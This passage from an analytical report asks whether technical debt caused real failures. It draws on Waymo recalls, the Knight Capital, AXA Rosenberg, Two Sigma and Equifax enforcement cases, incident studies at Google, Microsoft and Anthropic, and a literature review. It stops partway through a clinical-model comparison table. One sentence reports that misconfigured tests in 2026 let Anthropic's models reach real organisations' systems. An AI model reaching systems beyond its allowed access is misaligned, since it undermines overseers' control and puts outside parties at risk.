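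*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that recall documents list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Another Waymo tried to overtake police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic, and drove briefly onto the shoulder. California barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways because of "recurring incursions" into active construction zones. Waymo then stopped freeway trips across the country. It reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

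This sequence comes closer to showing technical debt than most of the other cases because the dates are public. Waymo knew in April that its cars could miss a closure, resumed freeway driving with operational measures, and changed the software only in June. One could call this a postponed repair and the seven entries in May its consequence.

The weakness in this argument is that the April cars missed signs at a ramp, whereas the May cars passed between cones in the next lane, so an update that enabled the software to read ramp signs might not have stopped the May cars. The June update was also a real attempt to fix the problem, so the autumn incidents may reflect its difficulty rather than neglect by the company. Waymo also withdrew its cars from freeways three times, so it did not simply leave a known hazard in use.

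### Harm before the delay

The other recall of November 2026 involved a longer delay. On 8 May, one of the police officers directing traffic at an intersection signalled a Waymo to stop. The car stopped, but passing traffic then hid the officer from its sensors. The way ahead looked clear, so the car moved off and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. The details come from *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* on the car news site AutoSpies, but the Straits Times report confirms the outline.

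The software apparently treated the signal as applying only while the officer was visible. Waymo began sending out a correction in mid-September and finished on 6 November, six months after the crash. In contrast, it had limited driving near possible floods on the same day a car entered one. A company can keep its cars off freeways and flooded roads, but it cannot easily predict every intersection where a police officer might appear.

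Six months is a long time to leave a known fault in cars on public roads, so the delay might count as debt even if the engineers were testing a solution. However, the only recorded collision happened before the delay, so the delay could not have caused it, and neither account mentions another crash during those months. Linking the collision to debt would require evidence that Waymo knew before 8 May that its cars lost track of an officer's signals.

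The flood case has a similar gap. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo reported that the car detected potentially impassable water on a road with a 40 mph limit and drove on at reduced speed. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026) places the event in San Antonio during severe weather. Nobody was in the car. The recall covers systems produced since March 2022, so the weakness may have gone unnoticed for up to four years. It would then be latent, but not necessarily technical debt, because stopping on a fast road is also dangerous and engineers may have chosen slowing down as a compromise. The report leaves the cause blank and does not discuss this possibility.

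### No documented harm from a stale map

No collision or injury in these recalls was attributed to an outdated map. Neglected map data could still cause a crash, since a driverless car might follow a lane that a road crew has moved or plan a turn at a junction that no longer exists.

The Phoenix events come closest to a failure caused by outdated information. The authorities had planned those construction zones in advance, and part of Waymo's response was to identify planned zones better, so more up-to-date information might have kept the cars away. But Waymo said its cars had failed to recognise closure signs, and it did not report that a map was out of date or that anyone had missed an update. In the flood recall, Waymo used maps as part of the repair, to keep cars away from risky roads.

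This section also has no documented case of a model becoming dangerous because its owners left it unchanged. The Tesla and school bus faults both appeared after an update, and the older software had not shown them in the weeks before. A rule requiring the newest version of every component would not have prevented either fault, and it would have spread the new software faster.

This absence is only weak evidence that stale maps and models are harmless. The form has no dedicated field for the age of a map or model, and companies often leave blank the field where they could mention it. A car that meets an unexpected lane may also slow down or request help from a remote operator, and a recall would not record either response.

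The recalls contain no attacks either. Every fault described in them arose without an intruder.

### Investigations without a finding

An open investigation is not yet evidence of a defect. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo vehicle struck a child who had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo said the child suffered minor injuries. NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that examines serious transport accidents, both opened investigations.

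Unlike most of the recalls, this case involved an injury. A careful human driver might also have hit the child, so investigators would need to know whether the software could have slowed the car earlier and, if so, why it did not. Without those findings, nobody can say whether the software had a fault, let alone whether a postponed repair caused it.

Like the medical device reports, the recalls give incident counts without total usage. Waymo told the Los Angeles Times in May 2026 that it was providing over half a million trips a week. At that rate, the 11 closed-lane incidents in the 40 days up to 9 November would amount to about one in every 260,000 trips. The rate for freeway trips alone must be higher, because many trips never use a freeway, and the rate per closed lane encountered would be higher still.

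Waymo also says that its cars have far fewer crashes with pedestrians than human drivers do. Even if that is right, a car can be safer than a human on average and still be worse at waiting for a stopped school bus. Before deciding on the December 2025 recall, the company's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, but the public report gives no figure for either humans or Waymo's cars.

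## Finance: what regulators found behind individual failures

After a serious failure in finance, a regulator often writes the public account, and it can compel the firm to hand over e-mails, server logs and old versions of its code. The resulting order may therefore include what the staff knew, when they knew it and what they failed to do, which makes it good evidence of cause. Carmakers, by contrast, write their own recall reports and can leave the cause blank.

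Enforcement orders cover only failures that led a regulator to act, so nobody can use them to work out how often old code causes losses. All four firms described here settled, at least two of them without admitting the findings, so no court tested the evidence. Regulators look for breaches of particular rules. No rule forbids technical debt, so facts about it tend to come out only when they help to prove a breach.

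### Knight Capital: code left over from 2003

Knight Capital was an American broker that accounted for about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order-routing program, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. SMARS once had a function called Power Peg, which counted the shares traded for each customer's order and stopped sending smaller orders when the customer's order was complete.

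Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its live servers, according to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission. In 2005, Knight moved the counting step earlier in the router's code and did not retest Power Peg. From then on, Power Peg would have sent orders endlessly if switched on. The debt was latent because nothing switched it on for seven years.

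The New York Stock Exchange planned to start a new programme for small investors' orders on 1 August 2012. Knight wrote code for the programme that would replace Power Peg and reuse Power Peg's flag, a yes-or-no marker that determines how the router handles an order. From 27 July, Knight installed the new code in stages on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check. The flag now activated the new code on seven servers but still activated Power Peg on the eighth.

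When the market opened on 1 August, the old code began trading. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want in some companies and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in others. It lost over $460 million on these positions. Sculley and colleagues put the loss at $465 million in their 2015 paper, which is consistent with the regulator's figure.

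Knight had several chances to notice the problem. From about 8:01 that morning until the market opened at 9:30, one of its systems sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these e-mails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the opening, senior employees saw a large position building up in an account with a limit of $2 million. But Knight had not connected this limit to any control that could stop the orders, and the monitoring screen didn't show the limit.

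The engineers then removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which allowed Power Peg to start on those as well. Going back to the previous version is a common emergency repair and helped Tesla in 2021, but it failed at Knight because the previous version contained the fault.

The evidence that debt contributed to this loss is unusually good. The SEC found that Knight had chosen in 2003 to leave the code in place, and it traced how the reused flag led to the unwanted trades. If Knight had deleted Power Peg, the missed server would probably have caused a much smaller problem, because the flag would have had no old code to activate. The old code was only one of the causes. The SEC names other precautions that could have prevented the loss, including a second check of the installation and a procedure for acting on the e-mails. It reports no evidence that anyone at Knight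 knew before August 2012 that Power Peg had stopped counting.

The trades also affected other investors. In 37 stocks, Knight made more than half of all trades while the price moved by more than 10%, so some people got a worse price and others got a better one. Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty (SEC, 2013), less than 3% of what it had already lost.

Sculley and colleagues cite Knight in their warning about dead experimental code, although Power Peg was a retired function rather than an experiment. The case shows how quickly neglected code can do damage once it controls automatic trades. It supports claims about machine learning only by analogy, because SMARS was an order router rather than a machine learning system.

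An earlier mistake at Knight is closer to a failure in a data pipeline. After a weekend disaster recovery test in October 2011, one of its trading desks was still using the test data on Monday morning and generated price quotes from them. Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. It then restricted the system's hours, made the system stop quoting after a trade and added a step to a checklist. But Knight still had no way to test whether its systems were relying on stale data, and the SEC criticised it for fixing only the exact problem that occurred. There might be no public account of this loss if Knight had not suffered a much larger one ten months later.

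### AXA Rosenberg: when a bug becomes debt

AXA Rosenberg, an investment manager in California, invested its clients' money using a quantitative model. According to InvestmentNews' *Axa pays $240M to settle claim it hid flaw in quant model*, the model's code contained an error from April 2007 that disabled a component that managed risk. When the model performed poorly, the firm at first gave other explanations. These explanations would have been easy to believe during the financial crisis, when many investments were losing money for reasons unrelated to software.

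InvestmentNews' *Barr Rosenberg barred from securities biz for life* reports that the SEC found that Barr Rosenberg, a senior manager, learned of the error in June 2009 and told others not to reveal it or fix it immediately. He informed the SEC's examiners in March 2010, after hearing that they planned an examination. The clients found out a month later. The SEC found that the error had affected more than 600 portfolios and caused about $217 million in losses. The firm agreed to repay that amount and pay a $25 million penalty.

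For the first 26 months, this seems to have been an ordinary bug that nobody at the firm had noticed. It became technical debt in June 2009, when Rosenberg knew about it and was postponing the repair. But he was not saving programmers any time. The SEC treated his conduct as concealment from investors, and calling it technical debt may understate the fraud.

The error caused losses because the model managed risk badly without one of its components. The $217 million total covers the whole error, so the cost of the delay alone is unclear. The fault was in the code, not in what a model had learned from data, and a test of that code might have found it in 2007.

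A senior executive at the firm also helped the investigation, and the SEC credited his cooperation by taking no action against him. Old versions of the code could have shown when the error first appeared, but not that a manager had asked his colleagues to keep quiet.

### Two Sigma: a known weakness and an insider

The harm at Two Sigma, a New York investment adviser, involved deliberate changes to models. The SEC (2025) announced in January 2025 that the firm had settled charges of failing to reasonably address known vulnerabilities in its investment models. Two Sigma repaid $165 million to the affected funds and accounts during the investigation and agreed to pay $90 million in civil penalties. The charges also covered poor supervision and a separate violation of the rule that protects whistleblowers, so the penalties reflect more than the model weaknesses.

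In September 2025, prosecutors charged Wu, a former employee whom Two Sigma had dismissed in 2024, with wire fraud, securities fraud and money laundering. According to the law firm Foley, they accuse him of tampering with the models' parameters and then, when Two Sigma discovered this, making more unauthorised changes to hide what he had done. These accusations are less certain than the firm's repayment of its clients.

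A parameter can matter as much as the code around it. Suppose a model multiplies its forecast of a share's rise by 0.5 and buys shares in proportion to the result. Changing the 0.5 to 1.0 doubles every purchase. The program will still run normally, and a reviewer who looks only at the code will see no change. A firm can protect itself by restricting who may change these numbers, requiring a second person to approve each change and keeping a log.

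The evidence of debt is stronger here than in the Knight case because the regulator charged that Two Sigma knew about the weaknesses and had not adequately addressed them. The imagined hospital similarly put off creating separate accounts for the jobs in its pipeline. Debt was at most half of the cause, though, since weak controls can let an employee tamper with a model, but the employee still has to decide to do it. Some modellers also need to change parameters for their work, so better controls would have made tampering harder but not impossible.

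The person accused at Two Sigma allegedly changed the models themselves, unlike the intruders in the reported attacks on Ray. He was an employee, so the case is not evidence that outsiders have found a way to do the same.

### Equifax: test code in a live scoring system

Equifax collects financial records on most American adults and sells credit reports and scores to lenders. Its Online Model Server calculates attributes, which are facts about a person's record, such as whether they have ever been 60 days late on a credit card bill. Scoring models then turn the attributes into a score.

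According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Consent Order* (2025), Equifax put "test code" into the live system when it changed the server's code on 17 March 2022. As a result, the server began to calculate some attributes from a fixed date instead of the current one.

The public documents don't give the fixed date, so this example is invented. Suppose a model deducts points for any late payment in the past 24 months. A woman who paid late on 10 February 2020 applies for a loan on 25 March 2022, more than 25 months later, so she should lose no points. If the server calculates from 1 January 2022 instead, the late payment appears to be less than 23 months old, and she loses points.

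The inputs to the scoring models had changed while the models stayed the same, much as in training-serving skew. Equifax also sold some of the incorrect attributes, so scores that other businesses calculated from them may have been wrong too. A lender could not easily have noticed the error from the score alone, because an incorrect score looks the same as a correct one.

Equifax began to investigate on 22 March, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Assurance of Voluntary Compliance* (2024), a settlement with the state. The company partly repaired the fault on 6 April and finished on 8 April, 22 days after the change. In a public statement, Equifax (2022) gave 6 April as the repair date and did not mention that the repair took two more days.

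The counts of people affected differ because they measure different things.

| What the count covers | People | Given by |
|---|---|---|
| Scores at least 10 points too low | Over 600,000 | CFPB |
| Scores that fell by 25 points or more | 139,000 | CFPB |
| Scores that shifted by 25 points or more | Fewer than 300,000 | Equifax |
| Lower scores in Pennsylvania | About 51,000 | Pennsylvania Attorney General |

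The figures of 139,000 and "fewer than 300,000" are compatible if some scores rose. National Mortgage News' *Equifax settles complaint of coding error impacting scores* reports that Equifax estimated about 76,000 lower scores for New York. The state counts leave out some people whose scores a company had checked without a full credit application. A letter from senators, published by Senator Warren's office, mentions a big bank that had received wrong scores for 18% of its applicants, with an average swing of 8 points.

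A lower credit score does not always mean worse loan terms. If a lender charges less to anyone with a score of at least 720, a fall from 790 to 765 will make no difference, but a fall from 725 to 715 will raise the interest rate. Equifax likewise said that a shift in a score did not necessarily affect a lending decision. The CFPB concluded only that thousands of people "may have been offered less favorable credit terms".

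The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Equifax Pays Penalty to Resolve Allegations that it Provided Inaccurate Consumer Reports* gives firmer evidence that the wrong scores led lenders and insurers to charge more for some loans and policies. Dozens of these companies later compensated customers, and Equifax reimbursed the companies. None of the settlements gives the total. People whom a lender rejected are harder to compensate, because a lower interest rate doesn't help someone who never got the loan.

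Equifax paid Pennsylvania $485,000 in a settlement in which it denied wrongdoing, and agreed to pay New York $725,000. The larger penalty of $15 million in 2025 covered both the scoring error and Equifax's handling of complaints about incorrect records, according to the CFPB's *Equifax, Inc. and Equifax Information Services LLC*.

### Was the old server to blame?

Equifax described the server as part of a "legacy, on-premise" environment, which it was due to replace with a cloud system. It said the new system would provide more controls and monitoring to help detect and prevent similar problems. If so, the old server lacked safeguards that the company knew how to provide, and the unfinished replacement was a form of technical debt.

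But the server's age alone does not explain how test code got into a live system, because a developer could make the same mistake in the cloud. Equifax also had a reason to emphasise the server's age, because it was telling investors and customers that an expensive modernisation would solve such problems. In *Open Letter from Mark Begor*, the chief executive promised an independent review, whose findings would be better evidence than the company's own explanation.

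The CFPB blamed a lack of reasonable procedures for updating the code, not the age of the server. The settlement with Pennsylvania also focuses on procedures, requiring Equifax to review any change that could lower credit scores before releasing it and to teach the relevant staff how to keep test systems separate from live ones. These requirements suggest what the state thought had gone wrong, but they do not prove that Equifax had skipped a particular test in March 2022.

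The same federal order contains better evidence of technical debt in another part of Equifax's pipeline, the dispute system, which is supposed to keep the data behind credit scores accurate. The company receives about 765,000 disputes a month from people who say that their records are wrong. It had no effective way to identify repeat disputes from people whose errors had not been corrected or had come back after correction. The CFPB found that Equifax had recognised this problem internally but had not devoted the resources to fix it.

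Information about earlier disputes was also spread across several systems, so staff had to piece together what had happened from incomplete records. The CFPB says that flawed dispute handling and other technology failures harmed millions of consumers by leaving wrong or incomplete information in their files. It doesn't separate the effects of the neglected software from those of bad policies, such as accepting almost any answer from the lender that supplied the disputed information.

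Another coding error shows that fixing software may leave wrong data behind. In March 2022, Equifax accidentally duplicated disputed debts in 46,400 people's files. It corrected the code on 12 April but did not finish removing the duplicates until at least November. During the cleanup, it found another 10,000 duplicates that its systems had created since January 2020. Some of the wrong data had been there for years, so the weeks taken to fix the code understate how long the errors lasted.

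### Guidance on model risk in banks

None of these four firms was a bank, but American bank supervisors have long issued the most detailed guidance on model risk, the danger of losses from models that are wrong or misused. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other banking regulators replaced guidance from 2011. The Federal Reserve expects the new version, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

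The new guidance does not require banks to document or monitor their models in any particular way. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, one of the three regulators, said the guidance contains no "enforceable standards or prescriptive requirements" and that a bank will not face criticism for failing to follow it (Reg Report, *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous*, 2026). Supervisors can still object when poor model management is linked to unsafe practices or a breach of the law (KPMG, 2026). A bank that never checks a stale model may therefore hear nothing from its supervisor until the model has contributed to a more serious problem.

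The regulators also withdrew older documents, including a 1997 bulletin on examining credit scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The new guidance covers predictive machine learning models but not generative AI or AI agents, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. In April, the regulators said they planned to request information about AI models, including generative AI and agents.

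Under the new approach, which the law firm Davis Polk describes as more "principles-based", regulators want banks to match their precautions to their size and to the risks of their models. There is a reasonable case for the change, since a small bank with one simple model might otherwise spend more on paperwork than it could ever lose through the model. But a bank that keeps fewer records will leave investigators less evidence of whether a postponed repair caused a failure.

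Binding rules on documentation have not always worked either. One rule required brokers such as Knight to keep a written description of their controls, review the controls regularly and have the chief executive certify them every year. The SEC found that Knight's staff had listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but had not considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Until July 2012, nearly a year after the deadline, the written description also left out the trading desk that had lost $7.5 million by using test data.

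## Surveys, incident logs and literature counts: how often it happens

To find out how common failures are, researchers have counted practitioners' survey answers, operators' incidents and published papers. The resulting percentages look alike but have different denominators.

### What practitioners report

The easiest method is to ask the people who build the systems. Recupito and others surveyed them in 2024 about nine types of debt in the code and architecture of AI systems. The survey drew 53 responses, according to the summary in *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues, 2026). It measured the impact practitioners perceived, and most of their remedies were manual and improvised.

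With 53 answers, a share near 50% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, even if the respondents are a random sample. A bigger problem is that the share of people who report a fault can be much higher than the share of systems that have it. If one project in ten had a serious data fault, about 65% of engineers who had worked on ten projects would have seen at least one. Several colleagues may also report the same failure. On the other hand, respondents can't report failures they never noticed.

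Estimates by practitioners can also turn into statistics as other people repeat them. Sculley and colleagues estimated their figure for glue code rather than measuring it. *Nice to Know*, a set of online study notes, describes a fraud detection system with roughly 2,000 lines of model code and 15,000 lines of glue code, and says that Sculley and colleagues found this ratio to be typical.

### Outages at Google

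Operators' logs depend less on memory than surveys do, because staff record incidents as they deal with them. In *How ML Breaks*, Papasian and Underwood (2020) examined outages in one of Google's largest and oldest machine learning pipelines. They sorted the failures by whether they involved machine learning and whether they were caused by distributed computing, which spreads work over many machines. A majority of the outages were not centred on machine learning and had more to do with distributed computing. The abstract of their talk gives no count, so the share could be 51% or 95%.

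This finding shows how many outages involved machine learning, but not how many were caused by technical debt. An overdue repair to the job scheduler is debt even though no model is involved, and a model can fail without any debt because of sudden drift that nobody could have prepared for. Suppose 60 of 100 outages have nothing to do with machine learning, and overdue repairs caused 20 of those 60 and 10 of the other 40. Debt would then have caused 30% of all outages, and two-thirds of those would be unrelated to machine learning.

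O'Reilly's *Chapter 1. Introduction*, from a book that Underwood wrote with Sculley and others, lists the most common failures in training pipelines. They include missing or badly formatted data, software bugs, wrong settings, shortages of computing resources and hardware faults, all of which also occur in data pipelines without machine learning. The chapter adds that models can fail silently, but it gives no frequencies for any of these failures.

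Outage logs are most likely to miss silent failures. In the talk *ML Outage Fable* (2021), Underwood said that model quality is hard to monitor, so the public is the first to detect many incidents. If so, some problems probably never reach the log.

### Incidents in Microsoft's AI services

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) used far more data in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*. They collected hundreds of thousands of incidents that Microsoft recorded between June 2020 and February 2024 in services such as Azure OpenAI, which gives customers access to the GPT language models. For comparison, they took an equal number of incidents from Microsoft's other cloud services. They did not disclose the exact totals because of company policy.

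| | Generative AI services | Other cloud services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that people reported, rather than automatic monitors | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| False alarms | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| Average time to contain an incident, in undisclosed units | 1.12 | 0.65 |

The monitors for generative AI missed more real problems and raised more false alarms, partly because the services were new. Almost 46% of the services were still in development or preview, and many of the monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of service. Borrowing a monitor that doesn't check the quality of a model's answers may count as technical debt if the team knows about the gap and postpones closing it. Chen and colleagues note that users often reported the incidents in which a model gave invalid output.

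To study symptoms and causes, the team selected severe incidents that had a detailed explanation. About half of these involved degraded performance, 35.7% were failed deployments and 14.5% were invalid outputs. The last figure is the closest the study comes to a share specific to machine learning, but it covers only severe incidents. These typically disrupted the service for many customers, so they would rarely include a slightly wrong answer that misled a few people.

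Two researchers sorted the incidents by hand, and their agreement on the causes scored 0.93, where 1 is complete agreement. However, they labelled the incidents several times and reported the round with the best agreement, so the score probably makes the categories look clearer than they are.

Bugs in the code caused 21.5% of the severe incidents, but only 7.6% of the fixes were changes to the code, so engineers must have ended at least about two-thirds of the bug incidents in some other way. They were under pressure to restore the service and preferred quick measures, such as going back to an earlier version. That can be a complete repair if the fault was new. If the fault stays in the code and the team forgets it, the quick measure has created technical debt, but the two percentages don't show how often this happened.

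An alert reproduced in the study lists 82 failures, six of which occurred because an application's secret keys had expired. This is an example of overdue maintenance, but the alert doesn't show whether anybody knew the keys were about to expire. Most of the other entries record only that a call to another service failed, which is too vague to show whether debt was involved.

### Three faults at Anthropic

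A detailed account of a few incidents can show whether debt was involved, but not how common such incidents are. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that degraded answers from Claude, the company's language model, in August and September 2025.

From 5 August, Anthropic's system sent some requests for its Sonnet 4 model to servers meant for much longer inputs. This affected about 0.8% of requests at first. On 29 August, staff made a routine change to how they shared traffic between servers, and two days later the figure reached 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server.

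All of these percentages describe the same fault, which a news report could accurately call trivial or widespread depending on the figure it used. If every request has an independent 0.8% chance of going to the wrong server, someone who sends 45 requests has a 30% chance of at least one error. The real errors were more concentrated than that, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the earlier ones. The share of misrouted requests also varied by platform, peaking at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud service and staying below 0.0004% on Google's.

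Another fault began on 25 August with a wrong setting on some of the servers. The model occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, or made obvious errors in code. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

The remaining fault is the one most clearly connected to technical debt. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word or word fragment. In December 2024, engineers found that the system sometimes dropped the most probable one, and they added a workaround. In August 2025, they traced the problem to calculations that used different levels of numerical precision. They fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround, which no longer seemed necessary.

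But the workaround had also been hiding a fault in another operation, which saved time by finding the most probable words approximately. For some combinations of settings, this operation returned completely wrong results. As in a correction cascade, a sensible repair made the output worse. The approximation was also no longer needed, because the engineers discovered that the exact calculation was now fast enough to use.

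This case meets three of the four conditions for showing that debt caused damage. The date of the workaround is known, as is how removing it led to the bad answers, and the engineers could reproduce the underlying fault. They could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4, though, so its full reach is uncertain. The evidence of harm is weak because the company describes worse answers but not what happened to anyone who relied on them.

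Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic did not start investigating until late that month. Its usual tests had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, so they took longer to find the cause. Those rules protected users, so it would be unfair to call them debt.

None of the three faults was in what the model had learned during training. Someone who classifies incidents by cause might therefore count all three as ordinary infrastructure failures, as Papasian and Underwood did with most of Google's outages. The share specific to machine learning would then be 0%, but it could be 100% if someone classified the same incidents by symptom, as failures of a language model.

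Nobody can calculate a frequency from this account, because Anthropic chose which incidents to describe and says it doesn't usually publish this much technical detail. In 2026 the company also disclosed that misconfigured tests had let its models reach the systems of real organisations.

Public databases of AI incidents cover many more companies, but they rely heavily on news reports. Journalists can often establish who was hurt and which product was involved, but they seldom see the system's settings or code history, so whoever adds a technical cause to the database entry usually has to infer it. The number of entries also depends on how much the press covers AI, so a rise may reflect more reporting rather than more failures.

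### What 45% of the papers means

Tukur and colleagues counted papers instead of incidents. They searched four academic databases for work published from 2015 to late 2025 and got 1,351 results. After removing duplicates and papers that were irrelevant or unavailable, they kept 60. Two members of the team labelled the problems in these papers, and the team condensed 101 labels into 31 types of debt. These are the three most common types and some others that matter for safety or security:

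| Type of debt | Papers | Share of the 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Data debt, including unstable data dependencies | 27 | 45% |
| Glue code | 18 | 30% |
| Test debt, meaning missing or outdated tests | 17 | 28% |
| Configuration debt | 12 | 20% |
| Old experimental or prototype code | 11 | 18% |
| Hidden feedback loops | 9 | 15% |
| Undeclared consumers | 6 | 10% |
| Correction cascades | 4 | 7% |

The 45% means that 27 of the 60 papers discuss data debt. It doesn't measure the share of AI systems that have data debt or the share of accidents it causes. Nearly every system might have some, or the papers might repeatedly discuss the same few examples. Tukur and colleagues warn that a type of debt can be serious even if few papers mention it.

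The selection rules also required a paper to discuss technical debt in AI systems explicitly, so an accident report that describes an overdue repair without calling it technical debt would not qualify. Researchers can also study code comments more easily than undeclared consumers, which might explain part of the difference between the 30% for glue code and the 10% for undeclared consumers.

The 60 papers are also not independent. The 2015 paper by Sculley and colleagues counts towards 12 of the 31 types. It is one of the six papers on undeclared consumers and one of the four on correction cascades. When a later paper repeats its examples, the count rises even though nobody has found a new case.

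Judging by their titles, at least two of the counted papers may not be about debt in AI systems. A 2016 study by Bavota and Russo is about self-admitted debt, apparently in software generally, and a paper by Albuquerque and others is about using "intelligent techniques" to manage debt. Leaving out both would reduce test debt from 28% to about 26% and hardly change glue code, so the ranking would stay the same.

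The manuscript also contains mistakes. It counts six papers on ethical debt but lists only four, and it gives the number of debt types as 32 in one sentence and 31 elsewhere. One list of related debts still has the note "not sure double check" next to it. The count for data debt matches its list of sources, but these problems are a reason to be careful with the finer distinctions.

### How the review connects debt with danger

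Tukur and colleagues link the debts to 6 safety concerns and 12 security concerns. They took the safety concerns from earlier literature and matched each with debts that could plausibly make it worse. For example, they connect poor reliability to data debt, known bugs and missing tests, because a model trained on bad data or released without proper testing is more likely to fail in unfamiliar conditions.

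Many of the arguments for these links are convincing, but the team did not test them against accident records or compare systems with more and less debt. Each of the six safety concerns is linked to exactly three debts. Measurement would be unlikely to produce such an even result, so the three are better understood as examples. The review's statement that the mapping "confirms" that debts are systemic vulnerabilities is therefore too strong.

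Every type of debt also comes with a "use case". In one, a bank renames some fields in its transaction records, and a fraud detection model misreads them and flags honest customers. In another, a company leaves an unused library installed, and a scanner later finds a critical security flaw in it. These stories have no citations and name no organisation, so they illustrate how a debt could do damage, as the imagined hospital does, but are not evidence that it has.

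The 18 concerns represent fewer than 18 distinct dangers because the categories overlap. Bias, manipulated inputs and the difficulty of interpreting a model appear on both the safety list and the security list. Data privacy and access control are separate security concerns, but the summary table links both to the same three debts: undeclared consumers, glue code and very large files that mix many functions. The safety list also includes data poisoning, which is an attack, and the security list includes a system's ability to shut down safely after an ordinary error.

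Undeclared consumers, configuration debt and hidden feedback loops are among the most plausible causes of accidents, but they are listed only under security, so a company that used the safety table as a checklist would overlook them. The simulations of policing, house prices and hospital alerts showed that feedback loops can distort a model's predictions without any attacker.

Tukur and colleagues acknowledge that they searched only four databases and selected and classified the papers by hand. They also acknowledge that the rarer categories are provisional and that nobody has yet tested their 34 recommendations in industry. The field, they say, has no standard way to measure how severe a debt is or how far its effects spread, so a forgotten comment and an unprotected control panel each count as one debt.

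### The rate that nobody has measured

A hospital or regulator would want to know how often debt in a working system hurts someone. That rate is

R = H / (N × T),

where H is the number of harmful events that would not have happened without the debt, N is the number of systems in use, and T is the number of years for which someone has watched them. Suppose a regulator follows 2,000 systems for three years and learns of 12 harmful failures. Investigators conclude that three of them would not have happened without a postponed repair. The rate is 3 in 6,000, or one harmful event per 2,000 systems per year. If half of the harmful failures went unnoticed, the true rate could be about twice as high.

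No source described here gives this rate. H is hard to measure because someone has to notice the failure, establish that it hurt a person or caused a loss, and show that debt was a cause. Microsoft's engineers recorded causes, but they counted service disruptions rather than injuries or losses to users. N is also unknown because there is no complete list of the machine learning systems in use, including the many that have never had a known accident. Reports on medical devices and recalls of automated cars have the same gap.

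Even a reliable value of R would need a comparison. If all software has some debt, as the 2025 Dagstuhl manifesto states, that comparison has to be between systems with more debt and systems with less. Suppose badly maintained systems have 2 harmful failures per 1,000 systems per year and well-maintained ones have 1.5. The difference of 0.5 estimates the effect of the extra debt only if both groups do similar work, because a badly maintained film recommender will probably injure fewer people than a well-maintained surgical robot.

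One company's good record can't establish how often harm occurs either. A company that has run 20 models for five years without hurting anyone has 100 model-years of experience. If each model had a 3% chance of causing harm every year, the company would still have about a 5% chance of seeing no harm in that time. It can rule out rates well above 3% with reasonable confidence, but not a rate of 1%, which would mean ten harmful events a year among 1,000 such models.

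Any measured rate could also go out of date quickly. *Forecasting Extreme Production Outages in Agile, Big Data and Machine Learning Services* (2025) explains that simple reliability models estimate outages poorly in modern software, because developers keep adding and removing defects and find them at a changing rate. The number of users also changes. At Microsoft, generative AI incidents rose almost tenfold after the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the popularity of the GPT models. If requests grew twentyfold over the same period, incidents per request would have fallen by about half.

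## Tests of remedies: what happens when debt is repaid

If technical debt causes failures, repaying it should make them rarer. A team can test this by repairing one pipeline and leaving a similar one alone, or by counting failures before and after a repair. Both give better evidence that debt causes failures than finding debt in a system that has already failed.

Before-and-after counts can make a remedy look better than it is, because teams often make repairs after an unusually bad month. Suppose a pipeline typically has three failures a month, and the team adds a check after a month with six. If the next month has three, failures have halved, but the check may have done nothing. Comparing the repaired pipeline with an unrepaired version avoids this problem. With clinical models, researchers can do this easily by running several versions on the same patient records.

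### Updating clinical models

EuroSCORE, a model that predicts deaths in hospital after heart surgery, shows what can happen without maintenance. According to *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, researchers compared its predictions with the results of 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, the average predicted risk was 5.6%, and 4.1% of patients died. By the end, the average predicted risk had risen to 7.6%, while the death rate had fallen to 2.8%.

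The simplest repair is recalibration, which adjusts the predicted risks to fit recent outcomes. A common version is

log(new odds) = a + b × log(old odds),

where the odds are the risk divided by one minus the risk. Changing only a, known as intercept correction, multiplies every patient's odds by the same factor. For EuroSCORE at the end of the period, that factor would be roughly 0.35, so a predicted risk of 20% would become about 8%. Retraining goes further and re-estimates the weight of every input, which takes more data.

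Researchers compared three versions of a model that predicts kidney injury after a heart procedure. They used records of 90,295 such procedures at US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals from 2013 to 2019.

| Version | Updates | Actual injuries per 100 predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | None | 75 |
| Retrained every year | 5 | 94 |
| Updated when monitoring showed a decline | 3 | 101 |

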